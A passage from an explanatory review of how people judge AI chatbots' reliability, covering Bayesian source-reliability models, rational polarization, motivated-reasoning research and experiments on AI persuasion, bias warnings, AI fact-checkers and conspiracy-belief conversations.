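2. A reliable source would assert H only if H were true, so the reader should think a reliable source as unlikely to assert H as H is to be true.
3. An unreliable source would be more likely than that to assert H.
4. If an observation was more likely under one explanation than under another, it should make the reader more confident in the first explanation.

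Hearing H should therefore lower the reader's trust. It multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by p/a. The woman's odds were 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and multiplying them by 0.1/0.5 gives 0.3, a probability of 0.23.

The premise about unreliable sources often fails, because an unreliable source may be unlikely to make a particular improbable claim. Suppose a reader asks when the Suez Canal opened and gives 1869 a probability of 0.05. An unreliable source that picked one of 100 years at random would say 1869 with a probability of 0.01. If the source says 1869, its odds of being reliable go up fivefold, even though the reader thought the answer improbable. The argument works best for yes-or-no questions, where an unreliable source has a good chance of giving the improbable answer.

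The effect on trust also depends on what kind of mistakes a chatbot makes. If its mistakes usually sound plausible, then a is high for plausible claims and low for odd ones. With a = 0.9, hearing a claim that the engineer already held at 0.9 would not raise his or her trust. And if an unreliable chatbot would assert the woman's improbable claim only 5% of the time, hearing it should raise her trust from 0.60 to 0.75. So readers can be wrong to treat every surprising claim as a sign of a bad source.

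This model makes the idealised assumption that reliable sources never err, which causes trouble when a chatbot contradicts itself. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) point out in *Formal models of source reliability* that a single inconsistency between a source's reports reduces trust to zero, so the reader has to ignore everything the source said on the matter. That is too harsh for a chatbot that answers correctly nine times out of ten. The philosopher Erik Olsson's rival model avoids the problem by letting reliability take any value between always wrong and always right.

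The calculation also treats an answer as an assertion with no supporting argument. When a chatbot gives an argument that the reader can check, the premises can persuade the reader whether or not they trust the chatbot, a point that Sperber and colleagues take from the philosopher Paul Grice. The assumption that a claim's truth is independent of the source's reliability also fails when the claim is about AI itself. For example, if a chatbot says that chatbots are usually accurate, the truth of that claim bears directly on whether the chatbot is reliable.

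### The charge of circularity

The woman uses her belief about nuclear power to judge the chatbot, and her judgment of the chatbot to revise her belief about nuclear power. She can do both at once without circular reasoning because she uses the chatbot's answer only once. She starts with a probability for each combination of the chatbot being reliable or unreliable and the claim being true or false, then rules out the situations in which the chatbot would have given another answer. The probabilities of the remaining situations determine both her new trust and her new belief.

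She makes a mistake, however, if she carries forward only those two numbers, her trust of 0.23 and her belief of 0.31. Suppose the chatbot repeats its yes, and an unreliable chatbot would toss a new coin each time. If she considers both answers together, her trust is 0.38 and her belief 0.44. If she instead applies the formulas to the second yes, starting from 0.23 and 0.31, she gets 0.16 and 0.42. Her trust falls when it should recover, because she has forgotten that the chatbot can be reliable only if its first answer was true.

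Merdes and colleagues regard the joint calculation as correct but doubt that people could carry it out, because they would have to remember every report and recalculate from scratch after each new one. Revising beliefs step by step is more realistic, but the result depends on the order in which the reports arrive.

Even a correct joint calculation depends on the reader's starting beliefs. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither their version of Bovens and Hartmann's model nor Olsson's model can accurately estimate reliability without a record of past success. Critics who call the method circular are therefore wrong about its logic, but they are right that it contains no outside check.

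### When the prior belief is wrong

Coal does cause far more deaths per unit of electricity than nuclear power, so the woman now trusts the chatbot less because it gave a true answer. If it tells her two more truths, on unrelated subjects, that she finds equally improbable, her trust falls to 0.06 and then to 0.01. If a source that answered by coin toss told her three falsehoods, each of which she thought 0.9 likely to be true, her trust in it would rise from 0.60 to 0.90. She would have made no error of reasoning in either case.

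Agreement from other sources can restore lost trust. If a second chatbot with independent errors also says that nuclear power is safer, the woman's trust in the first rises from 0.23 to 0.48. If a third agrees, her trust rises to 0.66, above where it began. Madsen and colleagues found that people's trust follows a similar U-shaped path when several sources support an unlikely claim. But chatbots that learned from the same texts may share mistakes, in which case their agreement should restore less trust.

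Merdes and colleagues tested whether the belief-based strategy makes people more accurate overall by simulating readers who received ten reports from one source. Some readers revised their trust after each report, using a step-by-step version of one of the two models, while others kept it fixed at 0.66. The two groups' final beliefs were about equally accurate. When the source consistently reported the opposite of the truth, both groups were misled, because consistently false reports agree with one another as much as consistently true ones do.

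In Olsson's model, readers who knew beforehand how often similar claims were true became better at judging the source, but their beliefs about the claim itself improved only modestly. When such claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, readers who revised their trust in the source relied so heavily on their expectations that they almost ignored its reports. Keeping trust fixed works surprisingly well, partly because a rough estimate of reliability is often good enough. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, identify conditions in which people who misjudge the quality of their evidence still reach accurate beliefs. Having many independent reports helps, as does being right about whether each one supports the claim or counts against it.

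A source can also take advantage of readers who judge it by their own beliefs. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) present an economic model in which consumers are unsure how good a news outlet is and reasonably infer that it is better when its reports match what they expected. News firms in the model respond by slanting their reports toward their customers' beliefs, which earns them a reputation for quality and can leave everybody worse off. The slant is smaller when customers get independent evidence of what happened, because they can then check the outlet's reports against it.

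### An AI that is better at some topics than others

The woman's distrust spread from energy to geography because the model uses a single reliability value for everything the chatbot says. People are more reliable on some subjects than others, and their incentives matter too. Sperber and colleagues give the example of trusting Joan on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. An AI may likewise be accurate about geography but inaccurate about energy statistics.

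Suppose the woman thinks there is a 20% chance that the chatbot's reliability on energy determines its reliability on geography, and that otherwise her original trust of 0.60 applies. Her trust on geography is then 0.2 × 0.23 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.53. When the chatbot says that Brazil is larger than Australia, her belief rises to 0.76 instead of 0.62, while the engineer's rises to 0.81 instead of 0.87. Most of the gap between them disappears because an odd answer about energy is now only weak evidence of how reliable the chatbot is on geography.

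Keeping a separate estimate of a source's reliability for every topic takes effort, and Sperber and colleagues note that people often settle for a general impression. Collins and colleagues found that people carried their judgement of a source over from one claim to another, but the paired claims were often on similar subjects, such as a cough remedy and a heart medicine or a horse race and a yacht race, so the finding does not show that people generalise too much. A reader has less reason to stop trusting a chatbot's translations because it gave a strange answer about diet.

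### When a claim counts against itself

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, hearing a claim never makes a reader believe it less. It multiplies the reader's odds of H by 1 + r/((1 − r)a), which is greater than 1 whenever the reader has any trust in the source (r > 0). If r is zero, the multiplier is 1 and the reader's belief doesn't change.

A claim lowers a reader's belief in it only if the reader suspects that the source is anti-reliable, meaning that it tends to say the opposite of the truth. Let s be the probability that the source always says the opposite. The source then asserts H with probability r + (1 − r − s)a if H is true and s + (1 − r − s)a if H is false. The second probability is larger when s is greater than r, so belief in H falls when the reader thinks the source is more likely to reverse the truth than to report it. With r = 0.2, s = 0.4 and a = 0.5, the two probabilities are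 0.4 and 0.6, and an undecided reader's belief in H falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Olsson's model gives the same kind of result when the reader's average estimate of the source's reliability is below 0.5.

Collins and colleagues found some sign of this in people. Participants rated how convincing a claim was, learned that it came from a disreputable source, such as a drug addict giving medical advice, and rated it again. Their ratings fell by 0.72 points out of 10 in one sample and 1.73 in another. The researchers take this as evidence that people treat such sources as anti-reliable. But the participants first saw the claim without any source and may have assumed that it came from someone sensible. If so, their ratings fell only because they dropped that assumption. Suspicion this strong would seldom be justified for an ordinary chatbot, though it would have been for the assistant that Jones and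 colleagues instructed always to argue for the wrong answer.

### Rational polarization

If readers allow for anti-reliability, the possibility that a source reverses the truth, the same answers can move their beliefs in opposite directions. Suppose the woman and the engineer both start with a probability of 0.5 that the chatbot is reliable, 0.2 that it reverses the truth and 0.3 that it tosses a coin. Its answer about nuclear power still raises her belief in that answer from 0.10 to 0.17, but she now gives a probability of 0.47 to its reversing the truth and only 0.13 to its being reliable. When it then says that Brazil is larger than Australia, her belief in that claim falls from 0.50 to 0.33, while the engineer's rises to 0.85.

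Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, identify when this kind of divergence can be rational, though psychologists have often treated it as proof of irrationality. Two people who differ only in how probable they think H is, and agree on how likely the evidence would be if H were true or false, must move in the same direction. They can move apart if something else also affects the evidence and they disagree about that. For example, high cholesterol might point to one disease in a patient with low blood sugar and to another in a patient with high blood sugar. Two doctors who disagree about the patient's blood sugar could then see the same cholesterol result and each become surer of a different diagnosis. Similarly, two people who disagree about a source's reliability can move apart after reading the same claim from it.

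Jern and colleagues apply this to a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study that found it deterred crime and one that found it did not. Both groups became more convinced of their own view. This could be reasonable if participants believed that researchers tend to find what they expect, and that most researchers disagreed with them. Suppose a supporter thinks that researchers would report deterrence half the time if it were real and a tenth of the time if it were not. The favourable study multiplies the supporter's odds that deterrence is real by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and the unfavourable one multiplies them by 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. Together, the studies multiply the odds by about 2.8. An opponent with the opposite assumption moves just as far the other way. Whether the participants were reasonable depends on whether they held such assumptions and had good grounds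 for them.

People can also diverge without suspecting any source of reversing the truth. Henderson and Gebharter show in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that starting with different views of the sources' reliability can be enough. If one chatbot asserts H and another denies it, an undecided reader who trusts the first at 0.8 and the second at 0.2 will give H a probability of 0.86, while one with the opposite trust levels will give it 0.14.

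Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, simulated communities of 30 to 90 people who cared only about accuracy. People who judged sources by their own beliefs were about as accurate as those with fixed trust, but their communities more often polarized, with some members almost certain the claim was true and others almost certain it was false. Among people who received evidence but did not talk to one another, polarization occurred only with belief-based trust. Communication made polarization more common, and more so in larger networks. The simulated people applied Olsson's model step by step, which is a shortcut, so some of the polarization may come from that and not from ideal Bayesian reasoning. In similar simulations by von Sydow and colleagues, communicating groups that revised their trust approached the truth faster at first, but some remained split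 between opposing views.

These models do not justify every kind of polarization. Dorst points out in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that people's beliefs often change in predictable directions as they sort themselves into ideological groups, which standard Bayesian reasoning does not allow. Under Bayes' rule, the average of the beliefs one might end up with, weighted by how likely each is, must equal one's current belief (the martingale property). In the original example, the woman expected a yes with probability 0.26, which would take her to 0.31, and a no with probability 0.74, which would take her to 0.03. The weighted average is 0.10, which is where she started. If she knew before asking that she would come away more opposed to nuclear power whatever the chatbot answered, doubts about its reliability could not justify the change.

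## Motivated reasoning and how to tell it from ordinary use of prior belief

The woman who opposes the nuclear power station may doubt a chatbot's favourable answer because she finds it improbable. She may also doubt it because she has campaigned against the station for a year and would hate to have been wrong. If her wish to have been right makes her doubt the answer more than her prior beliefs justify, she is engaging in motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants. She may not know whether she is doing this.

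### Accuracy goals and directional goals

The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She distinguished accuracy goals, the wish to reach the correct conclusion whatever it is, from directional goals, the wish to reach a particular conclusion. Kunda called reasoning under either goal "motivated", but most later writers use the term only for directional goals. A person can have both goals at once. The woman may want to know how dangerous nuclear power is and also hope to learn that it is very dangerous.

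In Kunda's account, people try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would convince a neutral observer, and they give up the conclusion if they can't. Directional goals affect which memories they search and which standards of evidence they apply. The woman could easily recall that chatbots sometimes invent facts, though she could not persuade herself that reactors burn coal. Because AI does make mistakes, a motivated reader has a credible reason to dismiss an unwelcome answer.

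### The classic experiments

The best-known evidence is the death penalty experiment that Jern and colleagues reinterpreted. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two studies. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which study found that the death penalty deterred murder. Students rated whichever study agreed with them as better conducted and more convincing, so the same method seemed sound or flawed depending on its result. Psychologists call this biased assimilation.

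Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, asked students to be even-handed in judging arguments about gun control and affirmative action. The students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They spent longer on opposing arguments, largely thinking of objections. When they could choose what to read, they favoured sources on their own side. These tendencies were strongest among students with strong views and among those who knew most about politics, which suggests that knowledge can help people defend the views they already hold.

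Many researchers have drawn the following conclusion from such experiments:

1. People rate evidence against their views as weaker than equally good evidence for them.
2. People who wanted only to be accurate would rate both equally.
3. People therefore want something besides accuracy, such as to keep their views.

The experiments support the first premise well because swapping the results between studies holds the quality of the methods constant. The dispute is about the second premise.

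### Whether an accuracy-seeker would do the same

A physicist will look harder for flaws in a report that somebody has built a perpetual motion machine than in a paper that confirms the conservation of energy. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, and the physicist need not want energy to be conserved to do it. It also produces the pattern that Taber and Lodge observed, in which people rated unwelcome claims lower, spent more time on them and raised more objections.

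Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, apply this objection to two common experimental designs. In Outcome Switching, which Lord and colleagues used, participants read about identical methods that lead to either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In Party Cues, they read identical information endorsed by either their own party or the other party. Either design isolates political motivation only if the change affects reasoning in no other way. But changing the conclusion also changes how well it fits the reader's prior beliefs, and changing the endorser may change how competent or honest the endorser seems. Random assignment does not separate these effects, because the motive and the other factors change together.

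In a 2019 review on climate change, Druckman and McGrath similarly argued that the evidence fits equally well with people trying to be accurate but disagreeing about which evidence is credible. Someone who believes that climate scientists exaggerate to win funding will discount their reports even without preferring a particular conclusion.

Other findings fit poorly with the idea that people mainly use their intelligence to defend their side. *Bayesian or biased?* compared the political beliefs people held after receiving information with those Bayes' rule would imply. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the Bayesian benchmark, and the study found little evidence that analytic thinking magnified political bias. In the two large experiments reported in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, party endorsements influenced people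 less when they also had information about the policy, but thinking harder did not reduce the endorsements' influence. People may therefore use endorsements partly as a substitute for information they lack.

None of this rules out motivation. The person who distrusts climate scientists may have come to distrust them because their conclusions were unwelcome. If motivation shaped only a person's starting beliefs, and the person then followed Bayes' rule in responding to new evidence, almost no experiment that tests responses to new evidence could detect the motivation.

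### Tests that separate wanting from expecting

Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree that a successful test of motivated reasoning must manipulate the directional motive. Another approach is to find a case in which prior belief predicts no difference in trust but what people want to be true does. Thaler (2020) constructed such a case with about 1,000 Americans in *The Fake News Effect*, and argues that motivation is needed to explain the difference.

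Thaler asked participants factual questions with numerical answers, on subjects such as crime and refugees. For each question, participants gave a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their number. The message came at random from either a True News source, which was always right, or a Fake News source, which was always wrong, and participants judged which source had sent it.

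Someone who thinks the answer equally likely to be above or below their figure should expect True News to say "higher" half the time. They should expect the same of Fake News, so the message reveals nothing about its source. In Thaler's model, a motivated reasoner adds a further term to Bayes' rule:

log odds of True News afterwards = log odds beforehand + log of the likelihood ratio + motive

The likelihood ratio is the probability that True News would send the message divided by the probability that Fake News would send it. Here both probabilities are 0.5, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. Any difference in trust between welcome and unwelcome messages must therefore come from the motive term or from a mistake.

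On political topics, participants rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be True News than messages that did not. Ratings of messages on neutral topics were in between. The partisan gap was significant on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans, and a second experiment a year later reproduced the main results. Participants may have misreported their medians. For example, a Republican might have named a moderate figure while privately expecting a higher one, which would make a "higher" message seem more likely to be true. Thaler checked for this and concluded that it was unlikely to explain the results.

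Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, object that people seldom get such artificial messages. Their own test uses the order of information. Under Bayes' rule, the same facts should lead to the same final belief in any order. But people can filter facts to suit the conclusion they want only once they know what it is, so those who learn it last have already taken in the unwelcome facts.

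In one experiment, 1,500 Americans judged real ballot proposals, such as a Colorado proposal on ranked-choice voting. They saw endorsements from politicians of their own or the other party, either before or after reading a reason for or against the proposal. In another experiment, about 1,500 people had to write an argument for or against a proposal, and learned which side to argue either before or after reading about the proposal. The table shows the effects, in percentage points, on how likely people said they were to vote for the proposal.

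| What participants learned | Effect if they learned it after the other information | Additional effect if they learned it before |
|---|---|---|
| Their own party, not the other, endorsed the proposal | 12.5 | −0.8 (could be due to chance) |
| They would argue for the proposal, not against it | 7.1 | 4.7 (p < .01) |

Party endorsements had a large effect, but seeing them first did not increase it. Little and Nunnari were looking for such an increase as a sign of motivated reasoning. Even without it, the same participants showed the classic pattern, rating reasons that fitted their prior view about 10 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale. The increase did appear when people had to argue a side. However, the proposals had supporters in both parties, and people might defend their party's position more eagerly on an issue that divides the parties, such as abortion.

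Lilley and Wheaton (2024) regard motivated reasoning as pervasive. In their test, as Little and Nunnari describe it, people changed their beliefs less in response to real information than when they considered the same information as a hypothetical, especially if it was unfavourable. Lilley and Wheaton argue that people have less reason to protect their beliefs from a hypothetical. But people considering a hypothetical also have to assume that the information is true, whereas they can doubt real information. Distrust of the source could therefore contribute to the difference.

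The better tests do not rule out motivated reasoning, but they suggest that it depends on the situation. Kim (2025), in *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts*, judges that earlier research does not justify claims that partisan motivated reasoning is pervasive or inevitable. *The Fairest Test*, a researcher's newsletter, describes a study that used GPT-3, an early language model, to write counterarguments on the issues each participant cared about most. Mild counterarguments made participants less certain, while vitriolic ones made them more extreme.

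### A chatbot accused of political bias

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether people resist a chatbot more if they hear that it favours the other party. The researchers asked Americans about six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Of the 2,414 people first surveyed, 93% held at least one. The 2,144 people in the final sample each discussed one of their own misconceptions with ChatGPT over three rounds. The researchers instructed the model, GPT-4.1, to persuade them of the economists' view without inventing evidence.

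Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens:

- a blank waiting screen
- a general caution that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced
- a short warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party, which could subtly bias its answers
- a long warning that added facts about Sam Altman, the head of the company behind ChatGPT, and a photograph of him with a politician from the other party

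Democrats who got the long warning, for example, read about Altman's $1 million donation to President Trump's inaugural fund and saw the two men pictured at the White House. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats and saw him pictured with Nancy Pelosi. All the facts and photographs were genuine.

Participants rated their agreement with the misconception from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation, and the researchers scored anyone who switched to the economists' statement as 0.

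| Screen before the conversation | Average change in agreement | Loss of persuasion (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | −1.20 | |
| Short warning | −0.93 | 23% (9 to 35) |
| Long warning | −0.86 | 28% (16 to 40) |

The general caution made no detectable difference. Among participants shown the blank screen, 34.4% reversed their view completely, either dropping all agreement with the misconception or switching to the economists' statement, compared with 22.1% of those shown the long warning. ChatGPT remained persuasive, but the warning's few paragraphs about its politics reduced its average effect by more than a quarter and complete reversals by more than a third.

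DiGiuseppe and Robison examined the transcripts to find out why. People might have used the warning as a shortcut and stopped paying attention, or they might have engaged to defend their side. The researchers counted participants' words and had another language model compare pairs of transcripts for argumentativeness and dismissiveness. People who got the long warning wrote more and argued more, but showed little sign of being more dismissive. The researchers conclude that this fits directional motivated reasoning best.

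### Defence or distrust

The fall in persuasion does not require a motive, because a less reliable source should persuade people less. In the Bayesian model of the previous section, suppose somebody gives the economists' view a probability of 0.3 and thinks that an unreliable chatbot would assert it half the time. If they think the chatbot is 60% likely to be reliable, its answer raises their probability by 33 points. If a warning lowers that 60% to 46%, the answer raises it by only 24 points. This loss of persuasion is similar to the one in the experiment. The experiment's design is a version of Party Cues, so the objection of Tappin and colleagues applies directly.

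Arguing back is better evidence of a directional goal, though someone seeking accuracy might do it too, just as a juror who learns that a witness has a stake in the verdict has good reason to want a tougher cross-examination. The extra arguing may also result from weaker persuasion rather than cause it, since people who still disagree after the chatbot's first reply have more left to argue about. The short warning reduced persuasion nearly as much as the long one, although it left out Altman's political friends. If hostility to the other party were the main cause of the reduction, the donations and photographs in the long warning should have made a bigger difference.

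Directional theories also predict that committed partisans will resist most, as they did in Thaler's experiment. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference between strong and weak partisans, or between people with more and less hostility toward the other party. This is some evidence against their reading, but their experiment could have missed a substantial difference. The long warning's average effect was 0.34 points, with a standard error of 0.086. If strong and weak partisans were equally numerous, the difference in effect between the two groups would have a standard error of about 0.17. The experiment would then have had 80% power only for a difference of at least about 0.48 points, which is larger than the average effect.

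The same caution applies to two other null results. Participants who said they knew more about their topic reacted to the warnings about as much as the others, as did those who trusted AI more beforehand. The knowledge question measured only how much participants felt they knew, and the trust result does not show whether the chatbot persuaded people who trusted AI more easily than it persuaded others.

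The warnings that ChatGPT was biased reduced persuasion whether or not the participant's misconception fitted their party's position. If a Republican who favours rent control reads that ChatGPT leans left, its argument against rent control should seem more credible, because it goes against the supposed bias. A Democrat who favours rent control and reads that ChatGPT leans right has a better reason to discount the same argument.

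Participants therefore do not seem to have thought carefully about which way the bias would push each answer. They may have reacted against a political opponent, or decided that a slanted chatbot is a poor source on everything. The comparison is rough, partly because the researchers counted worry about trade deficits as contrary to the Republican position, although President Trump has long complained about such deficits.

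An order test like that of Little and Nunnari could help separate these explanations. Half the participants would get the warning before reading ChatGPT's arguments and half afterwards, and all would then report their beliefs. The timing should not matter if the warning only makes the source seem less reliable, but an early warning should have more effect if it makes people read defensively. Everyone would need to read the same prewritten text, because in a live conversation an early warning changes what people write and so what the chatbot replies.

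### AI verdicts on congenial and uncongenial news

People may also see an AI's rating of someone else's claim. In *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, Manghi asked 76 participants at Luiss university in Rome to classify 30 short news items as true or false. People wrote the first ten. ChatGPT wrote the false items in the next ten, but participants did not know this. Each of the last ten came with a score from Grok, another AI system, for how likely it was to be true. Seven items in each set were true, and participants could earn €5 for a correct answer in each set.

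Average accuracy was 82%, 84% and 80%, with no significant differences, so the scores did not visibly improve accuracy. Participants rejected somewhat more true news than in the previous set (12.3% of all decisions compared with 8.3%, p = .055).

Participants tended to accept false news that suited their political views on subjects such as immigration, and to reject true news that did not. Manghi measured how strongly participants' views inclined them toward a mistake, on an index from −1 to 1. Each additional point on this index was associated with 6.3 percentage points more errors in the first set and about 15 more in the set with AI scores, a significant difference between the sets (p = .022).

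The AI scores may have made people more suspicious, mainly of news they disliked. But every participant saw the sets in the same order, and each set contained different items. More than a third of the decisions in the last set concerned LGBT rights, compared with 7% in the second. Adjusting for topic hardly changed the result, but the last set may have differed in other ways. A better comparison would show two groups the same items, with scores for only one group.

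People's error rate was also 26 percentage points higher when Grok's score was close to 50%, or 16 points higher after adjusting for the type of item (p = .10). Participants may have found these scores unhelpful, or the same items may have been difficult for both Grok and people. The errors were not significantly more political when the score was close to 50%.

Manghi does not claim to have identified motivated reasoning, since prior beliefs could produce the same mistakes. The payments make it less likely that participants were giving answers just to support their side, but payments cannot remove a sincere mistaken belief. Participants also had no information about the AI's accuracy, so it is unclear how closely they should have followed it.

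### AI as an apolitical fact-checker

Partisans often reject fact-checks that contradict their side, and they may suspect the fact-checkers of bias. Some of this suspicion has a basis. *Partisan Fact-Checkers’ Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals’ Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) cites research and media ratings suggesting that some fact-checkers lean to one side. An AI fact-checker might seem impartial.

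Chung, Moon and Jones-Jang (2023) tested whether the stated source of a correction affects partisan bias in an experiment with 645 Americans. According to the Institute for Public Relations, participants read a social media post with misinformation about Democrats or Republicans, then a correction labeled as coming from human experts, AI, a crowd of users, or experts working with AI. Partisans' ratings of the correction's credibility depended less on their politics when the label named AI or a crowd, but the partisan gap remained when it named human experts, alone or with AI. *How Can We Fight Partisan Biases in the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (Moon, Chung and Jones-Jang, 2023) reports a related experiment on Covid-19, in which AI labels also reduced what the researchers call motivated reasoning.

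That description assumes that the partisan gap measures motivation. If readers reject a correction only because it hurts their party, labeling it as AI-generated should make little difference, because the correction is just as unwelcome from a machine. If they reject it because they think human experts are biased, the AI label should make them more likely to accept it. The results fit distrust of the source at least as well as they fit motivation. A defender of motivated reasoning could answer, following Kunda, that people need an excuse to dismiss unwelcome facts and that the AI label removes one.

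A source may not need to look neutral to correct people. The 2025 paper on partisan fact-checkers concludes that their warnings can be effective too. AI may also lose any advantage it has as it becomes a political subject. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, most people who saw the blank screen had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, but one short warning made many more Democrats and Republicans see it as biased against them.

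## Whether strong prior attitudes block an AI's influence

If people argue against unwelcome information to protect their views, those with the strongest views should be the hardest for an AI to persuade. Psychologists often define a strong attitude as one that lasts and resists change, which makes this prediction true by definition. To test it, researchers have to measure strength in some other way.

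### Four kinds of strength

Extremity is how far an attitude lies from neutral, and certainty is how sure a person is of it. Importance is how much the attitude matters to them, and social support is how widely their friends and family share it. The woman who opposes the power station rates her support at 30 out of 100, which is not extreme, but she may be certain of her view, spend her weekends campaigning and have friends who all agree. A neighbour might rate the station at 0 without caring much about it or knowing anyone else who opposes it.

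These kinds of strength could affect persuasion differently. People may work harder to find objections when an issue matters to them, and someone whose friends all share their view may risk those friendships by changing their mind. Someone with an extreme attitude has more room to move toward the other side. For factual beliefs, extremity and certainty are hard to separate, because someone who is 95% confident that a theory is true is both sure and far from the midpoint.

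### Why researchers expected resistance

Theories of motivated reasoning predict that people look for counterarguments to information that contradicts a firmly held view, as Taber and Lodge's students did. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, note that doing so can weaken, cancel or reverse the information's effect.

Believers in conspiracy theories seem especially likely to resist persuasion, because they can treat any denial as part of the cover-up. Some researchers also think people hold such theories to signal loyalty to a group, in which case evidence would hardly matter. Costello and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which corrections of conspiracy theories and similar misinformation had modest effects, which often shrank or vanished among committed believers.

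But those believers may seldom have seen a good answer to their own reasons. Someone who thinks the moon landing was faked because the flag seems to wave needs to hear that a rod held up its top edge. Saying that historians reject the theory doesn't explain the flag. Few people know enough to answer every such point, but an AI model can often do so immediately.

### Conversations with conspiracy believers

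In two experiments published in 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had an AI model argue against participants' own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. Costello and colleagues later reanalysed data from 2,055 of these participants. Among participants with average trust in AI, the conversation lowered belief by about 17 points out of 100 in the first experiment and 13 in the second, compared with a control group. The effect was about as large two months later.

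The researchers ran two more experiments, reported in 2026, to find out why the conversations worked. The 2,193 American adults in the analysis all named a conspiracy theory and rated their confidence in it at 50 or more out of 100, averaging about 81. In the first experiment, 1,290 people each had one of eight versions of the conversation, seven of which changed a single feature.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
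|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants' own evidence left out of the statement they rated | 13.3 |
| Belief rated before participants gave their evidence | 10.3 |
| AI told not to use facts or arguments | 3.8 |

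The effect clearly weakened only when the AI was instructed not to use facts and arguments. It still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation on average, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The instruction removed evidence, sources and reasoning together, so the experiment does not show which of them mattered most.

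The debate and the advance warning are the most direct tests of motivated reasoning, because both should have put believers on the defensive. Neither clearly reduced the effect. But each comparison with the original version had 80% power to detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half the original effect. If the warning had weakened persuasion by a quarter, the study could easily have missed it. The warning was also milder than the one DiGiuseppe and Robison used, which described the chatbot as favouring the other party and did reduce persuasion.

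In the second experiment, 903 people either had the original conversation, read a single AI message tailored to their theory, or chatted with the AI about an unrelated topic. The original conversation lowered average belief by 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9. The single message lowered it by 11.8 points, so most of the effect did not depend on a back-and-forth discussion.

Regression to the mean explains little of the 14.6-point fall. Some people qualify for a study of believers because they happened to give an unusually high rating, and their next rating will tend to be lower whatever they read in between. That drop would also appear after the unrelated chat, but belief fell by only 1.4 points there.

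The evidence weakened many strong beliefs, but most participants still leaned toward their theory afterwards. Among those who started above the midpoint, 23% ended below it after the original conversation, compared with 1.5% after the unrelated chat.

### Whether the firmest believers moved less

Belief fell by 14.6 points on average, but some firm believers may not have changed their views at all. Costello and colleagues therefore tested whether the effect in the second experiment depended on characteristics measured before the conversation. The original conversation lowered belief by about 13 points on average compared with the unrelated chat. The table shows how much this effect changed with each standard deviation increase in a characteristic. Negative numbers mean that belief fell less among people with more of that characteristic.

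| Characteristic | Change in the effect (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Initial belief in the theory | −0.9 | −3.8 to 2.0 |
| Importance of the theory | −2.4 | −5.4 to 0.6 |
| Agreement among friends and family | −1.8 | −4.8 to 1.2 |
| Earlier exposure to counterarguments | −0.7 | −3.5 to 2.1 |
| Finding earlier counterarguments weak | −3.5 | −6.4 to −0.6 |

Strong prior attitudes did not block the AI's influence. Initial belief, the theory's importance to the person, social support and earlier exposure made no significant difference to how much the conversation lowered belief. Belief also fell among people who scored high on these measures. It fell by 9.8 points among those who called their theory very or extremely important, and by 7.3 points among the quarter who reported the most agreement from friends and family.

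Strong prior attitudes may still have reduced the AI's influence. All four estimates point toward resistance, and the effect among people who considered their theory very important was a third smaller than the 14.7 points among the others, though this could be due to chance (p = .112). The confidence interval for importance suggests that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if people one standard deviation above average in importance moved at least about 8.6 points less than people one standard deviation below, or about two-thirds of the average effect. The researchers also report Bayes factors that favour no moderation, but their calculation treats differences of up to 20 points per standard deviation as quite plausible, which tilts the result toward no moderation if the true resistance is modest.

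Social support did predict resistance to the single message, whose effect was 1.3 points smaller for each additional 10 points of support on a 100-point scale (p = .011). Among the quarter of participants with the most support, the message lowered belief by only 3.9 points (not quite significant, p = .054). A conversation may be better than a message at persuading people whose friends share their belief, but the difference between the two patterns could be due to chance (p = .267).

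The result for initial belief is stronger evidence against resistance than it looks. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that lowers one person's belief from 95% to 85% divides their odds by about 3.4, so the same evidence should lower another person's belief from 60% to 31%. If firm and mild believers' ratings fall by the same number of points, the firm believers have given the evidence more weight. This reasoning assumes that the ratings are real probabilities, which is doubtful when people choose a point on a slider. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, by contrast, people with stronger convictions moved less, but the AI agreed with many of them.

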